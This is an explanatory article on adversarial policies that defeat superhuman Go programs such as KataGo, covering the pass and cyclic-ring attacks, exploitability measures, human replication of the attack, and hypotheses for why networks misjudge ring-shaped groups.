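# Exploitable weaknesses in superhuman Go programs and real-time strategy agents

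## What counts as a blind spot in a superhuman player?

Since the late 2010s, the strongest computer programs have played Go better than any human, but amateurs who know one particular strategy can beat some of them. People have also found repeatable ways to defeat AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota 2. Many of these defeats result from a blind spot, which is a kind of situation that a strong player misjudges badly and that an opponent can bring about on purpose. The second condition matters as much as the first because a player will lose few games to a mistake that nobody can provoke.

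### The three games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. The opponent captures the whole chain by filling its last liberty, and then removes it from the board.

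A group of stones is alive, or permanently safe, when it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside the group. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone played on the last point of one eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is usually dead, even while its stones remain on the board. Sometimes two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack eyes, and each player races to fill the other's liberties first. Experienced players work out who will win the race by counting liberties in advance.

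A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives a few extra points (the komi, often 7.5) for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, have no such step, so with a few exceptions dead stones count as living unless they are captured before the game ends. A weaker player may place handicap stones before play starts. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a human professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

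In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy the other, all in real time. Players can't see much of what their opponent does until they send units to scout. In *AlphaStar* (2019), the article that introduced DeepMind's program of that name, its developers counted about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at an average moment of play and compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because it has no single best strategy.

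Dota 2 is played between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a "hero", and fog hides whatever the team's units and buildings cannot see. A match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI (2018) calls Dota 2 a real-time strategy game, but players usually class it as a "multiplayer online battle arena" because nobody commands an army.

### How a Go program chooses a move

Most strong Go programs now follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described for chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The part that proposes moves is called the policy network and the part that judges positions is called the value network, although in practice the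 two share most of their layers.

The program could simply play the move that the policy network likes best. Normally it searches first. It grows a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position at a time, and on each walk down the tree it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of the positions examined so far beneath that move, *P(c)* is the probability the policy network gives it, *N(c)* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *k* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has rarely tried. When the search stops, the program generally plays the move it visited most. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions examined before a move.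 More visits generally make a program stronger, but the search still relies on the value network to judge positions at the tips of the tree, and it corrects a misjudgment there only if it reads far enough ahead to expose it.

The program trains through self-play, starting with random moves and playing both sides of every game. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the value estimates towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the search's choices. The network thus learns to predict the result of a search, and the next search starts from better predictions. Silver and colleagues used no human games, and within eight hours of training AlphaZero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. However, generating the games required 5,000 specialised chips.

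KataGo used the same method but overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about one-fiftieth of the computing. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It needed less computing partly because it learned more from each game. AlphaZero's value network learns to predict only who will win, whereas KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point, so a misjudged corner produces an error signal in that corner. Wu also reduced computing by running a full search, of 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, on only a quarter of the turns and a faster search on the rest. A single network handles many board sizes and rule variants.

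Volunteers have continued training KataGo since 2020. Its public site now lists more than 106 million self-play games, and in August 2026 the project switched its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, call it the strongest open-source Go program and note that both amateurs and professionals study with it. Anyone can download it and run it on any position, which makes it an obvious program to attack.

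### Average strength and the worst case

When people call a program superhuman, they nearly always mean its average results. *Elo*, the most common rating system, gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game. The program came first in ten successive weekly standings, won 82.5% of 1,147 games, and beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. These results are strong evidence of how well it plays against the opponents it faced.

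A program's rating is weaker evidence of how it will do against opponents outside the pool used to rate it. Ratings put all players on one scale, which assumes that skill is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. If C beats A instead, the game is non-transitive, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that long-run ratings then depend on how often each player meets each of the others. KataGo's developers try to limit the problem by rating each network against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but they warn that the ratings may still be mildly inflated because KataGo networks only play one another.

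Estimates of how far KataGo exceeds humans rest on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest network of 2022 plays at the level of a weak professional without search, and better than any human from roughly 128 visits a move. They rated it at about 4,500 with 512 visits, when the top human was rated 3,845. They calculated this by linking results between several programs, one of which had beaten top professionals. The gap is large enough that the estimate is hard to doubt for ordinary games.

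Worst-case performance calls for a different measurement. Take one player's strategy, π, and hold it fixed. The best response to π is the strategy that scores highest against it, however badly that strategy might do against anyone else. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, write *u*(π, σ) for the average payoff to π when the opponent plays σ, and *v*\* for the payoff that perfect play guarantees. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, then measure the shortfall as

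$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The exploitability of a policy π is how much more a best response to π gains than a best response to perfect play would. If the two sides have different roles, as Black and White do, exploitability is the average of this difference over both roles. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the two measurements can differ. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If a population of opponents plays scissors 70% of the time, rock 20% and paper 10%, a player who always chooses rock averages 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 a game, the best any strategy can do against that population. But an opponent who always plays paper beats that player every time. Since perfect play guarantees an average of 0, "always rock" has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible.

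| Strategy | Average against the population | Result against its best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.6 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| Always paper | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| One third each, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always paper" has the worst average in the table, but it beats the strategy with the best average every time. Researchers call such a strategy an adversarial policy, a way of playing that beats one particular victim through legal moves but is weak against others. The person or program that uses it is the adversary. Wang and colleagues found the same cycle in Go. Their adversary defeats KataGo by luring it into building a ring-shaped group and then capturing it, KataGo defeats human amateurs, and human amateurs defeat the adversary.

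Programs that look equally good in ordinary play can also differ in how exploitable they are. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports on two programs for Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, whose results against each other and the rest of the pool were indistinguishable. When an opponent was trained specifically to beat each one, their approximate exploitability was 0.168 and 0.356. Even a near-optimal opponent may not reveal how exploitable a program is. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a simple learning program lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-optimal one, while the exact best response would have won about 2.4. Near-optimal play is hard to beat, but it isn't tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

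Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go is non-transitive, with a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, players use moves on one half of the board as a code. Each can signal at least 1,000 bits to the other while either can still win, so one can write strategies that recognise each other and then win or lose in any pattern, including a giant cycle. Such strategies play Go poorly, and Czarnecki and colleagues conjectured that cycles become rare as skill rises, which gives the space of strategies the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the tip. Their experiments on nine games were consistent with this. The triangle around KataGo does not contradict their theorem, but it is awkward for the conjecture because one of the three players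 is far above human strength.

### Why some weakness is certain

Go has approximately 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. KataGo's volunteers have contributed about 5.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> rows of training data, so the network has to generalise to all other positions from what it has seen. Nobody can compute perfect play on the full board, but exact solvers can check KataGo's moves on small boards and in specially structured endgames.

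Husna and Müller tested KataGo against a perfect solver in matches that started from won endgame positions. With 500 visits a move, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time. On 22 harder problems from the mathematical literature, a strong network with 100 visits picked a correct move in 73.6% of attempts. As the limit was raised in steps to 102,400 visits, accuracy improved at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo ranked losing moves higher however long it searched.

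KataGo makes endgame errors that an opponent with unlimited knowledge could exploit, but they are far from a serious blind spot. In the 22 problems, perfect play wins by half a point, and the positions are compositions that an adversary would struggle to reach from an empty board.

Exploitability alone doesn't show this difference. If a program always answers the same moves in the same way, anyone who has beaten it once can replay the game and win again, so a single losing line makes it maximally exploitable with that colour. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. If the victim is frozen, meaning it does not change while under attack, finding a best response becomes an ordinary learning problem with a single learner, and researchers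 can record how much training the attacker needs.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, which is to train an attacker against a program and report its win rate. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, because a failed attack may reflect only the attacker's limits. The paper recommends using the same attacking algorithm on every program under comparison, since a poor attacker makes its victim look safe.

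In a game as large as Go, we therefore need to measure how hard a weakness is to find and how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues track the adversary's win rate and the computing it uses in training and during play. Measuring the computing rules out a trivial kind of attack, in which someone trains KataGo for longer than the victim or lets it search more deeply and wins by being better at Go. The researchers also look for non-transitivity, because an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is very unlikely to be winning through general skill.

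## How can a weak player beat the strongest Go programs?

The idea behind the attack on KataGo came from an experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which one humanoid figure tries to run past another to a finish line. A blocker that had learned through self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games. The researchers then stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker solely to beat it. The new blocker dropped to the floor, never stood up, and won 86% of its games, after less than 3% of the training the runner had received.

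The blocker on the floor won by adopting particular postures that disrupted the runner's movements, not by getting in the way. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, ordinary-looking value, the runner could no longer see the blocker. It then beat the one on the floor 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the normal one. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

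Nobody knew whether this would carry over to Go. The robots were far below human ability, and a running robot can fall over after one slightly wrong movement. KataGo, by contrast, plays better than any human and searches ahead to check its moves. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### What the attacker may do

The adversary plays by the normal rules, placing a stone or passing on each turn. It has gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights. The victim is frozen, so it does not learn during the attack, just as a finished program does not learn when someone downloads it and plays against it.

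Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, gave their attacker more power by letting it add one or two meaningless stones to positions from recorded games, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. They kept only the changes that barely affected a stronger program's win estimate, then looked for positions in which the victim switched from a good move to an obviously bad one. With two extra stones, the attack succeeded on 58% of AlphaGo Zero self-play games against KataGo searching 50 positions a move. In one case, KataGo gave up the chance to kill a large group to save four of its own stones. Amateur players reviewed a set of the examples and agreed that the move was clearly inferior in 90% of them.

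An opponent could not set up these positions in a real game because each alteration includes a turn that belongs to the victim. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose the victim's moves could simply make it resign. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen to play a pointless stone. Lan and colleagues showed that serious errors occur in positions close to ordinary ones, but not that an opponent can steer a game into such a position, which a blind spot requires.

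### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary entirely in games against KataGo rather than through self-play. It learned only from its own turns, because imitating KataGo would not teach it how to beat KataGo.

The researchers also had to change the search. A normal search assumes that the opponent will choose moves the way the program itself would. That is correct in self-play but wrong against a different opponent, so the adversary's search uses KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn. From a position *x*, each walk down the tree continues to

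$$
\begin{cases}
\text{the move that the usual search formula ranks highest} & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\[4pt]
\text{a move drawn at random from } \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if the victim is to move}
\end{cases}
$$

Here π<sub>victim</sub> stands for the probabilities that KataGo's policy network gives to its possible replies. This search gives a trap a high value if KataGo tends to fall into it, even if a normal search would give the trap a low value because a competent opponent can easily avoid it.

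The model is imperfect because it assumes KataGo plays without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. That version predicts KataGo's moves far better, but it multiplies the computation needed by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the researchers used it mostly for tests.

The adversary's network starts from random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also makes training more likely to find a strange strategy rather than a slightly better version of KataGo. But a random player loses every game to a strong program, so the results give it no information about what might win. Wang and colleagues addressed this partly by keeping KataGo's extra training targets, the score and the owner of each point, which the network can learn even from a lost game.

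They also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to the next. In the longer of the two main training runs, it worked through eleven networks playing without search, then faced the strongest one with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. For these later stages, the researchers raised the required win rate to 75%.

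### The pass attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered some weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could have captured most of those stones and won easily. Instead it passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones counted as alive, and an empty region that touches both colours belongs to neither player. KataGo therefore scored for its stones but not for most of the space around them, while the adversary scored its whole corner.

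This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final stone, its network typically estimated a chance of winning above 99.5% and a winning margin of about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network evaluated the same games almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate such positions.

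The pass attack stops working when KataGo searches even a little. With the more accurate model of its opponent, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits a move but only 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. KataGo needs about 128 visits to play at a superhuman level, so the pass attack never beat it at that level.

Many Go players did not accept it as a real defeat. Lan and colleagues objected that people remove dead stones before counting, and that KataGo wins these games under that convention. Commenters in an online discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, argued over which rules KataGo had learned. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo trained on their version of Tromp-Taylor more than any other set of rules, that the network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early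 for human opponents' convenience. So KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. But the critics are right that it had correctly judged who controlled the board, and it lost because it stopped playing before it had secured the points.

The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it to pass while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory, which the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched program. KataGo's ordinary strength hardly changed. The patched version won about 46% of its games against the original, both without search and with 2,048 visits a move.

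The patch created a small weakness of its own. In Go, a *seki* is a stand-off in which whichever side plays first loses stones, so neither should play there. A program that is not allowed to pass eventually has to. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up these stand-offs. It beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

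### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo, and for a long time they seemed to make no progress. In the comments under the team's summary, *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers recalls that they considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the win rate suddenly rose.

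The adversary found its final strategy in stages. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's strongest network, playing without search, by attacking any large group that was short of liberties. It surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move, and KataGo often failed to detect that the group itself was about to run out of liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo used search. By 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly attacking groups that formed a ring, and towards 500 million it began to win consistently against KataGo with thousands of visits a move.

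The cyclic attack uses two encirclements, one inside the other. The adversary first plays a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. Unless KataGo breaks out, makes two eyes or captures the inner group in time, the adversary can fill the ring's liberties and capture it. The diagram shows the end of such a race in simplified form, with KataGo's stones as X and the adversary's as O.

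```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O . X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

The ring's only remaining liberty is the empty point. If the outer O stones are safe, the adversary can play there and capture all sixteen stones of the ring. If KataGo plays there first, it captures the eight stones inside and saves its ring. A human player would have counted the liberties long before this stage.

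Kellin Pelrine, a team member and 6-dan amateur, describes a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. KataGo played Black with the patch against passing and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine thinks a strong human in KataGo's position would also have been well ahead. On move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it ignored many of the adversary's moves there.

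On move 74 the adversary began using its "dead" stones to build a trap. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded the black stones around them, which had by then joined into a ring. KataGo could have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, at any time before move 189. Pelrine believes even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played none of them, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

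During most of these games KataGo's win estimate stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth. In another game in *Game analysis*, KataGo had 4,096 visits a move and lost its ring on move 273. Its estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then twice rose to 99% or higher and fell back below 1%, the second time by move 272.

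The final adversary won at every level of search that Wang and colleagues tried, using only 600 visits a move itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins against the patched KataGo | Adversary's wins against the unpatched KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
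| 10 million | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

The unpatched program did no better against the adversary than the patched one, so the adversary was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. KataGo is already far stronger than the best human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour to choose a move, even on expensive consumer hardware.

Finding the cyclic attack took much more compute than finding the pass attack. Training the adversary used about 2,200 V100-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary needed fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but most of the compute went to games late in the curriculum, when its opponent searched deeply before every move.

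The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it usually wins or loses by more than 100 points. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, and in all ten it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or a move later but did not, in some cases because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though its moves were also what one would expect from a program finishing off a game it was winning. The trap also needs space. During training, the adversary played on boards from 7-by-7 upwards, but it built rings and won only on boards of 12-by-12 or larger.

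### How much does extra search help?

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million. The further drop to 72% at ten million could be chance, since the 82% and 72% figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on a single thread.

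The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better, because the adversary's model leaves out KataGo's search and so predicts its moves less accurately as that search grows. Pelrine therefore chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move, each of them its last chance to win, and the researchers had KataGo search them for longer. The extra search corrected the mistake in most of these positions. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

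An adversary that trains against a deeper search learns to set longer traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by an earlier adversary, trained against at most 256 visits, with 25 wins by the final adversary over KataGo at ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Each additional move gives the search many more continuations to examine before it reaches the capture. Until then, the search relies on a value network that rates the ring as safe.

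In the most demanding test, the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits a move. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is roughly a hundred times the search that programs use in tournaments. The samples are small and one person selected the positions, but the two experiments are consistent with each other. More search lets KataGo avoid a given trap if the trap is short enough, and the adversary can respond by making it longer.

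Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching further seemed, if anything, to hurt. It wins because it has learned which mistakes KataGo makes, and it doesn't need to look far ahead.

### A novice beats the adversary

The same adversary loses to people who barely know how to play. Tony Wang, the lead researcher and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's site. Wang beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points.

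The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and received a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. Amateur ranks run from roughly 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards.

When the adversary played humans, its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it might have done better with an accurate model of a person. Wang and colleagues doubt it would have won many more games, because it also does poorly against some versions of KataGo that it wasn't trained to beat. Partway through training, for example, it began losing more often to a very early and weak KataGo network even as it improved against the strongest one. The team's analysis suggests that the early network was no better at recognizing the traps. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners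 do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

The adversary doesn't win simply because its moves are strange. The researchers wrote four simple programs inspired by its behaviour: one played random moves, one played random moves along the edge, one played in a spiral, and one mirrored the opponent's last move. Only the mirror strategy ever beat the patched KataGo, and very rarely.

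### How people use the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without computer help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a 9-dan KataGo-based program run by someone outside the team. It was then the strongest program available on the server. In the one loss, Pelrine still captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win.

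Pelrine also won after giving KataGo handicaps of three, five and nine stones. Nine stones is an enormous advantage. With it, KataGo had Pelrine's inner group surrounded from the start, and Pelrine's own encirclement had several gaps, but KataGo didn't use any of them.

*Human games* also lists wins against KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, so the method doesn't always work when a human uses it.

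In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had made filling the remaining gap in the ring KataGo's best move, so completing the ring was not the mistake. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo played on without defending it until move 210, when it could no longer save the ring and resigned.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives other players instructions for beating the programs. The player's inner group doesn't need to live, and the main task is to stop the program's ring of stones around it from escaping. The player then starts filling the ring's liberties, even if the program should win the race by a careful count. According to the guide, the program tends to play elsewhere, often making slack moves as if it were comfortably ahead, and the player can ignore many of them.

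A human can therefore follow the attack as a general plan, without memorising a sequence of moves. It still takes skill. Pelrine is an expert, and Wang and colleagues note that the attacker must also hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. The hardest part was discovering that rings were worth attacking, which later players can learn from the guide and the game records. People had studied with KataGo for years before 2022, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

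### Does the attack work on other programs?

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without further training, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs searched tens of thousands of positions per move and played at superhuman strength. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its opponents kept making moves it had not predicted.

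These rates are low, but high for a player whom novices can beat, since even the best humans almost never beat such programs. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are also more vulnerable than the rates suggest. Pelrine beat Leela Zero repeatedly, and other players have since used the attack to defeat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has independently confirmed both the cyclic attack and the pass attack.

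In the comments under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player offers a better explanation of why the human version of the attack transfers to other programs more easily than the adversary's. The programs misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among moves that all appear to win. The adversary has learned in detail which moves KataGo tends to choose, and it leaves open escape routes that KataGo is unlikely to take. Another program may take one by accident, without detecting the danger. The adversary even makes mistakes after reaching a winning position, because KataGo rarely punished them in training. Human attackers usually close off every escape once they are winning, and the player thinks this is why their version transfers better.

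Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. All these programs use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. But the type of network can't be the whole cause, since *Beyond the Board* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, also lost to the cyclic attack.

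## Why do Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups?

KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses a ring-shaped group. There are two main explanations for this error, and both could be true. One is that the network's design leads it to judge groups by a local procedure that fails on rings. The other is that self-play rarely produces a ring in danger, so the network has few examples to learn from. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation.

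### Does the ring itself cause the error?

The cyclic attack takes many moves to complete, so KataGo might simply fail to look far enough ahead. To check whether the ring shape itself matters, Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving a stone one space. These changes left the same groups alive or dead, kept the best moves the same and altered the score by at most one point. In the two pairs where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the closed and broken rings very differently.

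David Wu ran similar tests on KataGo and described them in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo had no trouble when the surrounding group did not link back to itself, even if it still enclosed the opponent's stones. The location of the ring's liberties, whether outside the ring or between it and the stones inside, made no difference. The post had questioned whether rings fully explained the errors, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the ring explanation, since KataGo handles such problems well until a large ring is present.

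A commenter under *Beyond the Board* suggested a different explanation for some later attacks: they delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network and the search to detect. This would help explain why extra search often fails to save KataGo. It doesn't explain why breaking the ring changes the evaluation when the best move and the fate of every group stay the same.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network, which had about forty main layers. Each layer outputs 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number, called an activation, for each point on the board. They compared the vulnerable network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. Given the same ring, the two networks had similar activations up to about layer 11 and then diverged, most clearly from layer 21 on. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across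 the entire board.

The same channels stood out when the researchers used only the vulnerable network and compared a position containing an unbroken ring with a matching position where the ring had a gap. The difference was smaller when the ring was alive, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring had a gap in both positions.

Some channels therefore respond to the closed ring, but this doesn't prove that they cause the misjudgment. Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may only reflect an earlier mistake, because the two networks start to diverge well before layer 26. A stronger test would alter the channels and see whether KataGo's evaluation recovers.

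Researchers have since done this kind of work on chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks the computations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, into interpretable features, follows how they combine in one detailed case, and checks the account by intervening on the features. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for rings in Go. An earlier study of the Go program Leela Zero, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examined ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it a single way to escape on each turn.

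### How could a network miscount a ring?

Wu's hypothesis is based on how a convolutional network passes information across the board. In each layer, a point receives information only from itself and the eight points around it, so information from the far side of a group moves one step per layer. Training adjusts each step separately, and Wu compares the process to a game of telephone.

A network built this way could learn to count liberties by passing totals along connected stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and its eastern neighbour reports three more. It then reports four to its western neighbour. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the number of liberties next to stone *i*, the total that it passes to a neighbouring stone *j* is

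$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}$$

where the sum runs over the other stones connected to *i*. Leaving out *j* prevents a stone from sending a neighbour's own count straight back to it. If the group is a line, or branches like a tree, every message eventually reaches an end, and each stone can add up the messages it receives to get the correct total. (This assumes that no liberty touches two stones, which would need a further correction.)

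A ring has no end, so a message can travel all the way round and add the same liberties to the count again. Suppose a ring of sixteen stones has a single liberty, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. After 16 steps, the count at a stone elsewhere in the ring includes that liberty twice, once from each direction. After 32 steps, it includes it four times. The error grows with every lap, so the procedure makes a group that is about to be captured look safe.

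A correct procedure has to track which points it has already counted. Wu notes that programmers also make the mistake of leaving out this step when they write code to explore a set of connected places. A procedure without it still works in nearly all games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, but a few layers of the neural network can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons occurs naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training therefore creates little pressure to devote capacity to the harder procedure.

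Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, but allowed that the details might be wrong. Nobody has found the sums above inside KataGo. KataGo's code already calculates liberty counts and supplies them to the network as inputs, and the network has layers that pool information from the whole board. So if double counting is the problem, it presumably arises when the network evaluates several loosely connected chains as one group, or estimates how a race for liberties will develop.

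The evidence is better for the general idea that Go networks rely on shortcuts. A commenter under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left, and concludes that such networks learn layers of heuristics that nearly always work, rather than a general method. Wu also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero. All three use convolutional networks, and all three badly misjudged the positions.

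### What happens without convolutions?

A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. If convolutions cause the error, a transformer should avoid it or at least make it less often. Before anyone had tried this in Go, Wu said either result was possible.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one with three of the convolutional blocks replaced by transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs. The test used 24 games in which the original adversary had built a ring against KataGo. Each network predicted who owned the ring's stones near the end of the game, and the predictions were scored by squared error, from 0 for a confident correct answer to 4 for a confident wrong one. The convolutional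 network's error averaged 2.58 and the mixed network's 1.07. In 11 of the 24 games, the convolutional network's error was above 3.5, which means it predicted the wrong owner with near certainty.

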